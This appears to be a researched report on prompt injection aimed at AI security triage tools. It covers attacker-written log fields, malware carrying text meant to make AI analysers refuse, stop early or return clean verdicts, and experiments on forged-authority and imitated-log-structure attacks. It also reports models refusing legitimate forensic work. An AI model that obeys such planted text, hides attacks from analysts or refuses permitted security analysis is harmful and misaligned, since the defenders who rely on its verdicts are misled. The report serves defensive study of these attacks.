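# Attacks on defenders' AI tools: managing security software that reads hostile content

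## What is AI triage, and why does it read text written by attackers?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team, in-house or hired, that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. It works from telemetry, which is the logs, metrics, traces and alerts that systems record about their own activity. Much of the work is triage, the first sorting of alerts and flagged files into harmless, suspicious and malicious. Triage determines which events a person investigates, and nobody looks at the rest again.

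An AI triage tool is a language model that does part of the work of sorting security evidence. It reads the evidence and classifies it, summarises it or recommends a response. Some of these tools are agents, meaning they can also call other tools, for example to run a command or change a setting. Much of the evidence contains words that an attacker chose, and some malware now carries text meant for the AI model that will analyse it.

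### One alert, from web request to analyst

Suppose a stranger probes a retailer's website for a SQL injection flaw, a weakness that lets text typed into a web page run as a command on the site's database. A web application firewall, which filters traffic in front of the site, matches the request against known attack patterns and blocks it. The firewall also logs the time, the sender's network address, the web address requested, how the sender's browser identified itself, and the decision to block.

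That record goes to the retailer's security information and event management system (SIEM), a searchable store for telemetry from the whole organisation. Detection rules run over the store, and one might fire when a single sender causes twenty blocks within a minute. The rule then creates an alert and copies in the fields an analyst will want, including the requested web address.

A first-line analyst opens the alert and checks whether any request from this sender got through and whether the web server did anything odd afterwards, such as start an unfamiliar program. If nothing turns up, the analyst closes the alert. Otherwise, the analyst passes it to a more experienced colleague.

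SIEM rules are only one source of the alerts and reports that SOCs handle. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 86% of respondents' SOCs respond to alerts from endpoint software, which is installed on laptops and servers to protect them, 78% to automated SIEM alerts, and 77% to reports from users. Nearly all the SOCs do triage, though not always with their own staff. Organisations often hire an outside company to monitor alerts on nights and weekends, or to review them first and escalate some to internal staff. That company may be a managed service provider (MSP), which runs IT or security for many clients.

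*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (October 2026) starts from the observation that the vast majority of alerts do not correspond to a threat anyone needs to act on. Analysts cannot keep up with the volume. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a survey by Dropzone AI, a vendor of AI for SOCs, in which 55% of alerts were never investigated and only 2% of organisations fully investigated every one. Dropzone has an obvious interest in that finding, but it is plausible that many alerts go uninvestigated, and this explains the appeal of AI that can read every alert.

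### Where the model sits

In the retailer's case, a language model could do four jobs. It could classify the alert. Microsoft describes a Phishing Triage Agent that reads emails users have reported and labels each one a real threat or a false positive. The model could summarise several hundred log lines in a paragraph for the analyst. It could recommend a response, such as blocking the sender or doing nothing. It could also act on its own by closing the alert or changing the firewall setting.

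Products increasingly combine these jobs. Microsoft has extended its triage agent from email to some identity and cloud alerts, and also offers an agent that works through up to about 100 megabytes of security data in a multi-step investigation. The benchmark in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tests a similar design, in which the system receives one alert and then searches a live SIEM for supporting evidence. A tool built this way selects which further records to read, so the model can read text that was never in the original alert.

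The best figure on the use of AI triage that does not come from a seller is from Crowley's survey of 444 respondents, published by the SANS Institute, a training organisation. It found that 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, 36% as part of a defined SOC workflow and 43% outside one. The 79% overstates the share of SOCs with a language model reading their alerts, because "AI or machine learning" also includes older statistical detectors. The survey also had vendor sponsors. Dropzone, a vendor, gives its own figure of 39% of respondents with AI in full production.

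The 43% deserve more attention because an analyst who pastes log lines into a general chatbot exposes the verdict to the same attack as a purchased product does, probably without anyone having tested for it. Satisfaction trails adoption. In the SOC-CMM maturity survey of roughly 200 SOCs, reported in a vendor-written article in The Hacker News (2026), about 10% said AI had delivered excellent value, about 19% good value, and the remaining 71% some or none.

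### Instructions and evidence in one stream

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. A triage tool has to fit everything the model needs into that one sequence. *The blind sentinel*, the Emerging Evaluations Project's test of an AI log summariser, used a simple prompt. It opened with a sentence giving the model the role of a SOC analyst, then presented the log excerpts, and then asked for a summary. The attacker's words were inside one of the excerpts.

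Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. A database, for example, can receive a query and a customer's name through separate channels, so nothing in the name can run as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model has no such separation because it does not distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token. Prompt injection exploits this. In indirect prompt injection, the form that matters for a SOC, the attacker places text in material the model will read later and writes it so that the model treats it as an instruction or as trusted fact.

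Attackers can also plant text that doesn't look like an order. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) describes text made to look like a senior colleague's note approving the event, and text that imitates the end of the log and then gives a finished verdict. Getting a malicious event labeled harmless this way is called suppression.

Developers try to counter these attacks by training models to rank the operator's instructions above anything in the evidence, and by marking the evidence as data. David C argues that such measures make an attack harder but impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. He therefore calls language models "inherently confusable", and says designers should limit what a confused model can do instead of expecting a complete fix.

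### Which parts of the evidence an outsider writes

An attacker-controlled field is a part of a log, email or file whose content an outsider chooses. Pandey and Bhujang list several found in ordinary logs, and emails, files and code contain others.

| Evidence | Attacker-controlled field | How the words get there |
|---|---|---|
| Web server and firewall logs | Requested web address, submitted form data | The sender writes them, and the log keeps them even if the firewall blocks the request |
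| Web server and firewall logs | Browser identifier ("user agent") | The sender's software supplies this label and can put any text in it |
| Login records | Attempted username | Many systems log the name even when no such account exists |
| DNS logs (records of name look-ups) | Domain name | The attacker registers a domain and invents the labels in front of it |
| Email | Subject, body, many headers, attachment names | The sender writes them |
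| Programs and documents | Readable strings, file names, embedded descriptions | The author can include text that the program never uses |
| Source code | Comments, names of variables and functions | The programmer writes them for human readers, and the computer ignores the comments |

Other parts of the same records are safer because the defender's own systems generate them. An outsider can influence the time of the request, the firewall's decision and the server's response code, but cannot write sentences into them. The provenance of a piece of data is a record of where it came from and whether an outsider could have written it. A tool can easily lose this information when it flattens a log entry into one line of text for the model.

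Text planted in a log does not always reach a model. Logging software may cut a long field short or alter its characters, and a tool that fetches only the most relevant records may miss the one with the planted text. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster from Salesforce at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, catalogues attacker-controlled fields that make it into a working company's SIEM and tests whether text in them reaches and steers the agents built on top of it.

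### Why security is a harder case than most

Hidden instructions are a problem for any AI system that reads outside material. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling a recruiter's AI model to approve it. But most applicants don't do this, and a recruiter can throw out a tampered CV without losing much.

A SOC's evidence is a record of what adversaries did, so the records that matter most normally contain text written by attackers. That text is also easy to deliver. In the setting Pandey and Bhujang study, the attacker has no password, no access to the internal network and no way to change logs after they are written. The attacker sends traffic to a public website, and the defender's own systems store it and pass it to the model. One request can carry both the intrusion attempt and the text meant to explain it away.

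Discarding the suspect text is a poor solution because the text is often the evidence. The requested web address shows that the stranger was trying SQL injection. A browser identifier can reveal the attacker's scanning tool. Nobody can judge a phishing email without its body. Even the planted text is worth keeping, because an honest customer has no reason to address a company's security software, so a person who notices such a message learns something useful about the sender.

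The attacker has limited information. Pandey and Bhujang assume an attacker who knows that a language model reads the logs but has not seen its prompt, and an outsider will often not find out whether the text worked. These limits matter less when the product is on open sale, because an attacker may be able to get a copy and practise on it.

### Older attacks on defenders' tools

Security software has always had to read hostile input, and attackers and researchers have turned that against it for about two decades.

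On 6 June 2007, Cid (2007), in *Remote log injection on DenyHosts, Fail2ban and BlockHosts*, disclosed flaws in three free tools that watch login records and block any network address with too many failed logins. His accompanying article, *Log injection*, published under the name dcid, explains how the attack works. The tools searched each log line for a phrase indicating a failed login, followed by an address. The line also contained text typed by the person connecting, so an outsider could type the phrase with somebody else's address after it, and the tool would block that address. One of the tools would also accept a word meaning "everyone" in place of the address and block the whole internet. Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher, replied that he had reported similar attacks the year before, and Cid (2007) agreed that log injection was "nothing new".

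Ormandy later joined Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for serious software flaws, and Ormandy (2016) published a set of vulnerabilities in the scanning engine shared by all Symantec and Norton antivirus products. The engine unpacked compressed programs to inspect them, relying on sizes stated in the file. A file with mismatched sizes could overwrite memory and let the attacker run code, which on Windows would run in the most privileged part of the system. The victim did not have to open anything, because an arriving email was enough to start the scan. Ormandy advised network administrators to count antivirus as "a significant tradeoff in terms of increasing attack surface".

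A year later he and his colleague Natalie Silvanovich found a similar flaw in the engine behind Windows Defender. Microsoft (2017) confirmed that merely scanning a crafted file could give an attacker control of the machine, but knew of no attacks using the flaw when it issued its advisory. CERT-EU's *Critical Microsoft Scripting Engine Memory Corruption Vulnerability* (2017) explains that the damage could be so large because the engine ran untrusted scripts with full system rights and without a sandbox, the sealed-off environment that normally confines such code.

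The closest precedent for planted text dates from 2019. Cylance sold an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or benign. Researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber found that the model was strongly biased towards one game. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, appending selected strings to malicious files got all ten of the top malware programs of May 2019 past the product, and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported success rate as about 85% and Cylance's own figure as 50%. The strings did nothing when the program ran and were there only to influence the classifier. Cylance patched the product within days, but the CERT Coordination Center did not expect an easy solution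 to the broader weakness.

Language models reduce the skill needed to attempt an attack. Cid had to find a carelessly written search pattern, Ormandy had to corrupt memory in a controlled way, and Skylight Cyber had to take a model apart to learn which strings it favoured. An attacker facing an AI triage tool can start with a sentence of plain English and need not know which product will read it. Prompt injection is also harder to fix. A tighter search pattern closed the hole Cid found in DenyHosts, and a routine engine update fixed the Defender flaw, but David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a fix of that kind. Plain language doesn't guarantee success, though. In log experiments, the bluntest commands often fail, while text that forges authority or imitates a verdict works much better.

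## What have malware authors done to interfere with AI analysis, and has it worked?

Malware authors have been putting text aimed at AI models into their programs since about January 2025. The early examples were meant to make the model classify the file as harmless, while several later ones were meant to make it refuse or abandon the analysis. Talos, the security research group at the networking company Cisco, tested such text and found that the best techniques produced the attacker's desired result in about 35% of runs. There is still no confirmed case of such text fooling a named security product during a real attack.

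### What the text is for

Malware authors have long hindered analysis by compressing or encrypting their code, or by making the program behave harmlessly when it detects a sandbox. These tricks hide the malicious part, whereas text planted for an AI model to read is deliberately left in the open.

Malware authors have had three aims. The most obvious is to get a false clean verdict on a file. Some authors instead try to make the model refuse the task by putting something in the file that sets off its safety rules. Others try to make the model, or the software around it, stop early so that it never reaches the malicious code.

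Some malware authors attempt more than one of these in the same file. The text usually does nothing when the program runs, as was the case with the strings that got malware past Cylance's product.

### FRUITSHELL and Skynet

The earliest example on record is FRUITSHELL, a short script in PowerShell, the command language built into Windows. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), Talos's survey of malware that addresses AI tools, also treats it as the first. The script opens a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker, who can then run commands on that computer. Its author gave the variables names such as "apple" and "banana" to obscure the code, and put a two-line comment for AI models at the top. The comment falsely described the file as a prime number generator that needed no analysis. Google's threat intelligence team has reported FRUITSHELL in active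 use.

Other attackers copied the comment. Researchers first noticed FRUITSHELL through VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded files with dozens of antivirus engines and shares the files with researchers. Over the next 15 months, Fetterman found the same words in nine more scripts by at least four actors. None was a version of FRUITSHELL, and some were far more advanced. Copying two lines takes little effort, so the reuse is poor evidence that the lines worked, but it suggests that several attackers expected an AI tool to read their code.

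Somebody anonymously uploaded Skynet, a malware prototype, to VirusTotal from the Netherlands in early June 2025. In *AI Evasion* (2025), the security company Check Point presented it as the first documented case of malware designed to trick AI security tools, though FRUITSHELL appears to be about five months older. Parts of Skynet did not work, and it printed information about the computer on the screen instead of sending it to the attacker's server, as finished malware would have. Check Point thought it might be a test run or an early experiment, and named no suspect.

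Skynet's author included text ordering the model to forget its previous instructions, act as a calculator and reply with a set phrase saying it had found no malware. Check Point ran the file through its own analysis system, in which a language model uses tools to work out what a compiled program does. The model classified the file as malicious and noted the attempted prompt injection in its answer. One trial on one system is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the log experiments in which blunt commands often failed.

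### Shai-Hulud, Hades and a flood of agreement

The next cases come from attacks on the software supply chain. Programmers build much of their software from free packages in public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Attackers publish malicious packages there or tamper with legitimate ones. Security companies scan new packages automatically, sometimes with language models, so attackers have good reason to expect that an AI will read what they upload.

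Shai-Hulud is a worm, a program that spreads by itself, in this case through npm packages. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, mentioned in *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) that the worm's leaked code contained an "Anthropic Magic String" intended to stop Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from analysing it. The name suggests a fixed sequence of characters that makes Anthropic's models refuse, of the sort developers can use to test how their software handles a refusal. If so, the worm's author did not have to persuade the model of anything, but the string should have no effect on other companies' models. SentinelLABS names no actor and reports no test of the string.

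Hades, a related supply-chain campaign, became public in June 2026. Socket, a company that scans open-source packages, found PyPI packages in which a long comment came before malicious JavaScript. According to *GuardBreaker* (2026), by the security company ESET, the comment combined fake system instructions with text on subjects that AI companies' usage policies prohibit.

The comment's position at the top of the file was probably deliberate. A scanner may send the model only the beginning of each file to save time and money, and that part might not include the malicious code. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Socket's view that in a weak system the comment could cause a refusal, confuse the model or lead to a premature verdict. Socket also thought that conventional checks would still work, including rules that match known code patterns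 and tests that detect scrambled data.

StepSecurity, another company that investigated the campaign, found a more direct version. ESET describes it as a prompt telling any model that read the file to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. The people behind Hades therefore seem to have tried both to make models refuse and to make them give a false verdict.

ESET also describes an npm package whose main file repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times before a malicious script. The author apparently hoped to fill the language model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. An attacker can cut an analysis short this way without giving the model any instructions.

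### macOS.Gaslight

macOS.Gaslight is a program for Apple computers that can steal browser data and a copy of the database where the system keeps passwords. It also lets its operator run commands remotely. Somebody uploaded it to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026, and SentinelLABS analysed it in June. SentinelLABS has high confidence that it belongs to a cluster of Mac malware aligned with North Korea. Its evidence is that Apple's built-in malware scanner detects the file under a rule from a family that SentinelLABS associates with North Korean activity, and that a sibling of the file also triggers a second such rule.

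The file contains 3.5 kilobytes of text with 38 fake system messages. Triage tools often put markers around the text they extract from a program to label it as data. Gaslight's author imitated such markers. A model that mistakes an imitation for a real marker may assume the data has ended and treat the next lines as messages from the tool.

Some of those lines look like reports of an expired access token, a process killed for lack of memory, a full disk and a series of failed operations. Others are false warnings about injection vulnerabilities. SentinelLABS believes the author wanted the model to abort, cut short or refuse the analysis. The earlier cases relied on a single block of text, and none tried so hard to make the model's session appear to be failing. Gaslight's author also used few conventional anti-analysis tricks.

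SentinelLABS does not report testing the messages on any model. It reports that no static engine on VirusTotal had detected the file by 23 June, but this is little evidence of whether the planted text works. Static engines mostly look for known patterns in a program without running it, so a fake error message would not affect them.

### GuardBreaker

In September 2026 ESET described a much simpler trick, which it named GuardBreaker. UAC-0099, a hacking group that ESET considers aligned with Russia, had attacked a target in Ukraine using a script written in VBScript, an old Windows scripting language. The script was meant to download and install MATCHBOIL, a malware downloader that only this group uses. A comment in the script contained a request for guidance on building a nuclear weapon.

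AI companies train their models to refuse questions about making nuclear weapons. The author apparently hoped that a model scanning the script would refuse to continue after reading the comment and never reach the malicious code. ESET infers that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system. This is plausible because in other recent attacks the same group checked whether the victim's computer was running IDA or Wireshark, two programs that analysts use.

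Of these cases, GuardBreaker has the clearest link to a particular operation, since the group and the target's country are both known. But the news site BugsToday, in *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026), pointed out that public reporting had not identified any model or product that the comment got past.

| Case | Date | Reported by | Suspected actor | What the author wanted | Known result |
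|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | About January 2025 | Google, Fetterman | None named, but at least four others reused the comment | No analysis, or a clean verdict | In active use, effect on targets unknown |
| Skynet | June 2025 | Check Point | None named | Clean verdict | Failed in Check Point's test |
| Shai-Hulud string | By June 2026 | SentinelLABS | None named | Refusal by Claude Code | No test reported |
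| Hades | June 2026 | Socket, StepSecurity | None named | Refusal or early verdict, and in one version a clean verdict | No confirmed success |
| macOS.Gaslight | June 2026 | SentinelLABS | Cluster aligned with North Korea | Aborted, shortened or refused analysis | No test reported |
| GuardBreaker | September 2026 | ESET | UAC-0099, aligned with Russia | Refusal | No confirmed success |

### What Talos found by searching

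Most of these cases became known because a company found one unusual file and wrote about it. Fetterman's survey, published in October 2026, used a systematic search and covers 84 samples from January 2025 to July 2026. Talos sorts them into four families, or groups of related programs: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. Three of those names do not appear in the other companies' reports. Security companies often give the same malware different names, so the reports may overlap, but the practice is probably more widespread than the well-known cases suggest.

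Talos looks for such files with CAIRN, a toolkit that Fetterman described in *Introducing CAIRN* (2026). CAIRN searches information about files, including their readable text, records of what they did in a sandbox, and labels from antivirus engines, but never downloads or runs them. Up to 24 filters pick out candidates, including one that looks for text addressed to AI analysis systems. Further rules then separate files that merely contain something related to AI, such as a model provider's web address, from files with several signs of real use and files that match a known family.

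A search of this kind easily finds FRUITSHELL's comment because the author addressed it to AI models by name. It could miss GuardBreaker's comment, which looks like a question typed into a chatbot, and it could also miss a phrase repeated until the context window is full. The 84 samples may therefore understate how many such files exist. They are also not a count of attacks, since one author can produce dozens of samples of the same program and researchers upload their own experiments.

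The techniques have become more advanced. The Talos newsletter *Making sure the checks get printed* (Cadieux, 2026) describes techniques ranging from simple comments telling an AI tool to ignore a file to "template spraying", which targets specific models. Chat models learn from conversations in which fixed markers separate the operator's instructions from the user's messages, and these markers differ between model families. Template spraying presumably means scattering imitations of several families' markers through a file in the hope that one set matches those used by the model reading it.

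Some malware authors combine planted text with other attacks. Cadieux reports that malware in the MANTLEMAZE family abuses vulnerable drivers, the software that controls hardware, to disable endpoint protection from the core of the operating system. This attack can succeed regardless of how an AI model classifies the file.

Talos also measured how well planted text works. Fetterman reports that the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs, and calls the effect inconsistent. Cadieux gives 35% as the rate for these techniques in general, but Fetterman's wording is more precise and implies that the other techniques did worse.

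How much a 35% success rate matters depends on the company's other defenses. Suppose a company receives 20 malicious files containing the most effective kind of text and lets a model alone decide which to block. At Talos's rate, the attacker would get the desired result with about seven. If the company also runs conventional detection, the attacker has to defeat that too. The rate will vary with the model and how the tool presents the file, so a security team cannot assume it applies to its own product.

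Planted text also carries a risk for the attacker. Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect it, because it has to be in plain text for the model to read. They still have to look for it, though, and the static engines on VirusTotal had not flagged Gaslight a month after its upload, even though it contained 38 planted messages.

### Why stop the analysis instead of faking the verdict?

Skynet's author wanted a false verdict, whereas the Shai-Hulud string, Gaslight and GuardBreaker were designed to stop the analysis. This shift in goals is far from complete, since FRUITSHELL's author had already suggested skipping the file in 2025 and somebody behind Hades still wanted a clean report in 2026. But attackers have several good reasons to prefer stopping the analysis.

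It is difficult to make a model call malware harmless. The model receives the malicious code along with the attacker's instruction, and developers train models to ignore such instructions. The attacker may also have to guess how the tool records its results. Skynet's author told the model to reply with a set phrase in capital letters, which helps only if the rest of the software accepts that phrase as a clean verdict.

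An attacker can trigger a refusal by using the model's training instead of working against it. A model that declines to discuss nuclear weapons is behaving as intended, and its developer has good reason to keep that rule. The attacker also doesn't need to know the tool's output format. Fake errors have a similar advantage. Access tokens do expire and computers do run out of memory, and stopping is often a sensible response to such errors when they are real.

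Models also refuse some security work when no attacker has tried to make them refuse. Cisco Talos, in *The story behind the intelligence* (2026), calls this a "safety penalty" and gives the example of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, whose main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data during a breach in July 2026. Another Talos newsletter, Bianco's *Sorry, I can't help with that* (2026), argues that defenders should be able to customise models' guardrails, and some models with fewer security refusals exist for this purpose. Malware analysis already involves material that resembles a request for help with hacking, so a planted comment may need to add little to trigger a refusal.

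The attacker's gain from a refusal depends on how the rest of the system handles a missing answer. For example, a mail filter might send every attachment to a model and block only those the model labels malicious. If the model refuses to examine an attachment and returns no label, the filter delivers it, just as it would if the model had wrongly labeled it clean.

A more careful programmer would make the filter hold the attachment until it has a result. This protects the employee, but someone has to examine the file, and an attacker who sends enough of them can create a backlog. ESET suggests that attackers could also cause delays by steering AI agents towards actions that need human approval. A delay helps the attacker if the same malware is already running elsewhere in the organisation.

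An incomplete analysis may be harder to notice than a refusal, which usually leaves a message declining the task. A model that has read only the first part of a long file may return an ordinary-looking summary of that part, and an analyst in a hurry could assume it covers the whole file.

A false clean verdict still gives the attacker one big advantage over a refusal by closing the case. A refusal can draw attention because ordinary invoices and contracts seldom cause one. If an organisation has a person review every refusal, the attacker gains some time but no longer gets the file through automatically.

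### Has planted text fooled a real product?

Most of these authors almost certainly intended to interfere with AI analysis. FRUITSHELL's and Skynet's authors wrote directly to AI models, and Gaslight's author imitated the format of an AI triage tool, which is hard to do by accident. The intent behind GuardBreaker is slightly less certain because its comment does not mention AI. But a question about nuclear weapons has no obvious purpose in a script that downloads malware, and the natural explanation is that it was meant to make an AI model refuse to analyze the script.

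There is much less evidence that these attempts have worked. Talos's 35% figure comes from test runs, and Skynet failed in Check Point's system. No organisation is known to have missed an infection because planted text in malware misled its AI tool.

The absence of known victims is only weak reassurance, however. Researchers found all these files because somebody recognised them as malicious. If planted text had worked, the AI tool would have closed the alert and probably nobody would have looked at the file again. The organisation might have discovered the infection months later by another route, with no particular reason to check what the model had read.

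The companies reporting these cases also have a commercial interest in publicizing a new kind of attack, but they have mostly been restrained. Check Point said plainly that the attempt it found had failed, ESET calls GuardBreaker a very simple attempt at prompt injection, and Fetterman stresses how unreliable the technique is.

### How common is it outside the laboratory?

A count by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, seems to make the whole subject less urgent. In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42 examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 of them, or 3%, on customers' computers. It found no evidence that the other 97% had reached a customer, and says Palo Alto's products blocked every sample that tried to.

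The count relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files' contents. Unit 42 collected the hashes of 405 files from its own analysis service, VirusTotal and published research, then searched for them in records from computers that ran its endpoint software between December 2024 and June 2025. A separate search of files that firewalls and endpoint software had sent for analysis found about 15 to 20 of the 405. Many of the rest were demonstrations. Some were ransomware that demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover the money. Others came from companies testing their own defences.

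This is useful evidence about AI-linked malware in general, but very weak evidence about planted text. Unit 42 included any sample in which AI played a part in the malware, its delivery or its branding, even cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the file name. Most of the 12 files on endpoints were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers believe was written partly with a language model. The others included a fake recipe app and a fake Dropbox installer. Unit 42 does not describe any of the 12 as containing text meant for a defender's AI tool.

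The figure is also older than its publication date suggests. The endpoint records end in June 2025, the month Skynet appeared and about a year before the reports on Hades and Gaslight. A search by hash finds only exact copies, so it will miss a script if an attacker changes even one character.

The 3% figure is the share of a research collection that turned up among one company's customers, not the chance that an organisation will encounter AI-linked malware. A single file can reach many customers, and the fake recipe app alone appeared in more than 50 organisations. Planted text can also do harm without reaching an endpoint, since a package scanner may pass a file to a model before any programmer installs it.

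Unit 42 argues that AI changes how people write malware but not how the malware runs, so existing detection methods still work. Much the same applies to planted text. GuardBreaker's comment did not change what the script did, so software that watches for scripts downloading programs would have been as likely to catch it with the comment as without it. These checks help only if the AI tool cannot overrule them or switch them off.

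Two other companies have published counts of AI-related attacks. In *Fake AI, real malware* (2026), Sophos reviewed cases from its managed detection service for the year ending in June 2026. It confirmed 34 of the 86 cases tagged for AI involvement as hostile AI activity, and added four that its analysts had identified separately. In one of the four, an attacker had used the coding assistant Cursor to help evade detection. In another, a fake website for Anthropic's Claude delivered malware.

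Arctic Wolf, another security company, could link only 1.4% of the AI-assisted malware it studied to targeted attacks, known groups or criminals seeking money. That supports Unit 42's view that most such malware comes from people experimenting. But 39% of Arctic Wolf's samples evaded every signature-based antivirus product when they were collected, so an organisation that falls back on signatures when its AI tool fails would miss much of this malware.

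These counts mostly cover attackers who use AI to write malware or use an AI company's name to spread it. To measure how often planted text reaches defenders, someone would have to collect the files on which defenders' AI tools refused or stopped early, along with a sample of those the tools called clean, and check by other means what they contained.

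## Can text planted in logs change what an AI tool concludes?

In experiments, text planted in logs has made language models label attacks harmless, leave them out of summaries and advise against responding. Success rates range from zero to 100%, depending on what the attacker writes, what the analyst asks for and which model reads the logs. Even an AI tool that only gives advice can lead an analyst to close an alert about a real attack, and one that can also run commands gives the attacker more options.

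### Forty-eight tests on one model

Pandey and Bhujang give the clearest comparison of different kinds of planted text. The attacker is the outsider described earlier, and the defender's model cannot call tools or delete evidence. The model labels a log entry, summarises it in free text or recommends a response.

They tested four kinds of planted text:

- A direct command tells the model to ignore its instructions and call the event harmless.
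- A false claim of authority is a forged note of approval, for example from the SOC's administrator.
- Imitated log structure is a fake end to the log followed by a verdict.
- Fake encoding puts a direct command behind a prefix that makes it look like encoded data, to confuse keyword filters.

Each kind was tested under four defence settings. In the weakest, the model received a one-line description of its role and all the log fields run together. Structured prompting put each field between tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. Sanitising added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases before the model read them. Constrained output kept the tags, dropped the filter and limited the answer to a fixed form, such as one of three labels or one of three prewritten recommendations.

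Pandey and Bhujang tested gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on every combination of four kinds of text, four settings and three tasks, for a total of 48 conditions. Each condition used 200 synthetic log entries, of which 120 recorded malicious activity such as SQL injection or attempts to log in with stolen passwords. They added the planted text to one randomly chosen attacker-controlled field in each malicious entry.

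An attack on a label counted as successful if the model labeled the malicious entry harmless, and an attack on a recommendation if the model recommended doing nothing or discouraged escalation. A summary failed if it accepted the planted instruction, omitted the attack or described the activity as harmless despite contrary evidence in the log.

### Which kinds of text worked?

Direct commands never got a malicious entry labelled harmless in any setting. They worked slightly better on summaries, but their success rate never exceeded 15%. Fake encoding failed on every task. The other two kinds of planted text were far more effective.

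| Planted text | Task | No defence | Structured prompting | Sanitising | Constrained output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority | Label | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| False authority | Summary | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| False authority | Recommendation | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Imitated structure | Label | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Imitated structure | Summary | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Imitated structure | Recommendation | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
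| All four kinds | Average of all tasks | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

The main rates are uncertain by about 7 to 9 percentage points either way, so small differences in the table mean little. But a forged note from a colleague changed the model's verdict on 82 of 120 attacks (68%), which is a large effect, and the difficulty of the logs does not explain it. When the same kinds of attack came with a direct command instead, the model labelled none of them harmless, so it could evidently recognise them.

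The averages in the last row understate the risk because they include two kinds of text that almost never worked, which an attacker has no reason to keep using. For false authority and imitated structure alone, the average success rate is about 51% with no defence and about 24% with constrained output. Sanitising did about as well, so these simple defences each cut the success rate by roughly half.

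These figures come from one small, older model reading invented logs, and they could be badly wrong for a current product. Such results age quickly. For example, Pandey and Bhujang also built a simple simulator based on earlier research, and it predicted that direct commands would fool an undefended classifier 92% of the time, but the real figure was zero.

A larger experiment found much higher success rates. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained planted text. Without defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average, and a combination of defences reduced this to 8.4%. These attacks had a wider range of goals, including causing false alarms and leaking information as well as hiding activity, so the average is not directly comparable with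 Pandey and Bhujang's 26.6%. The gap is still a good reason not to treat any single rate as typical.

### One request, from website to summary

Suppose the stranger probing the retailer's website puts a SQL injection attempt in the web address, followed by a line break, a marker that looks like the end of the log, and a short line with a verdict of harmless. The website's software logs the whole address.

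Later an analyst asks the AI tool to summarise recent activity. The tool copies the log entry into the model's prompt, including everything the stranger wrote. The prompt appears to contain a complete log followed by somebody's conclusion. The model writes a summary that agrees with that conclusion, because such a summary is a natural continuation of the prompt.

In Pandey and Bhujang's example of this attack, gpt-4o-mini summarized the entry as "routine application traffic", although the SQL injection was plainly visible in the log. An analyst who reads only that summary has no reason to open the entry.

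### Why are summaries the weakest task?

A model that labels a log entry makes one decision, but a model that writes a summary must also choose which facts matter, what to leave out and how much doubt to express. Planted text can influence any of these choices.

A bad summary is also harder to detect automatically. A SOC can watch for a sudden rise in harmless labels, but a summary that leaves something out adds no false label to count. When Pandey and Bhujang used imitated structure against undefended summaries, 96% of the attacks succeeded, yet they scored none of the outputs as containing an explicit harmless label. (The summary they quote says that the entry "has been classified as benign", so they presumably counted only formal labels.) Most of the damage came from missing or softened descriptions.

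Attacks on recommendations succeeded less often, at most 39% of the time, but a success has more direct consequences because the analyst receives a recommendation to do nothing about a real attack.

Planted text can also put false details into an otherwise accurate summary. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* (2025) describes tests by SpiderLabs, the security company's research team. The tester put an instruction in the browser identifier of a web request, telling the model to replace the sender's network address with another and not mention the change. The model complied and got everything else right. The same technique worked on a different model when the tester used the username in a failed remote login.

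In a third test, which LevelBlue published later, the planted text was in a failed Windows login. The summary wrongly attributed the attempt to an unrelated payroll computer and recommended that the analyst investigate the false address. An attacker could use this to keep a small security team busy while attacking elsewhere.

Plain instructions worked for the tester but had little effect in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, possibly because the tester asked for a small change to the summary, whereas a direct command tells the model to abandon its task. But LevelBlue showed one successful response per example and did not name the models, so the tests show that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

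### Does a fixed output format help?

Restricting a model's output to a fixed format does not stop planted text from changing its conclusion, because the model reads that text before it answers. If the text leads the model to classify an attack as routine, the model can report that error with a permitted label or a prewritten sentence just as well as in free prose. This is why imitated structure still spoiled 38% of Pandey and Bhujang's summaries under constrained output.

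False authority even succeeded more often at changing labels under constrained output (33%) than under structured prompting alone (15%). Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a forced choice between two answers made the model more likely to defer to the forged role. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because their format also allowed the label "suspicious" and they did not test the explanation separately.

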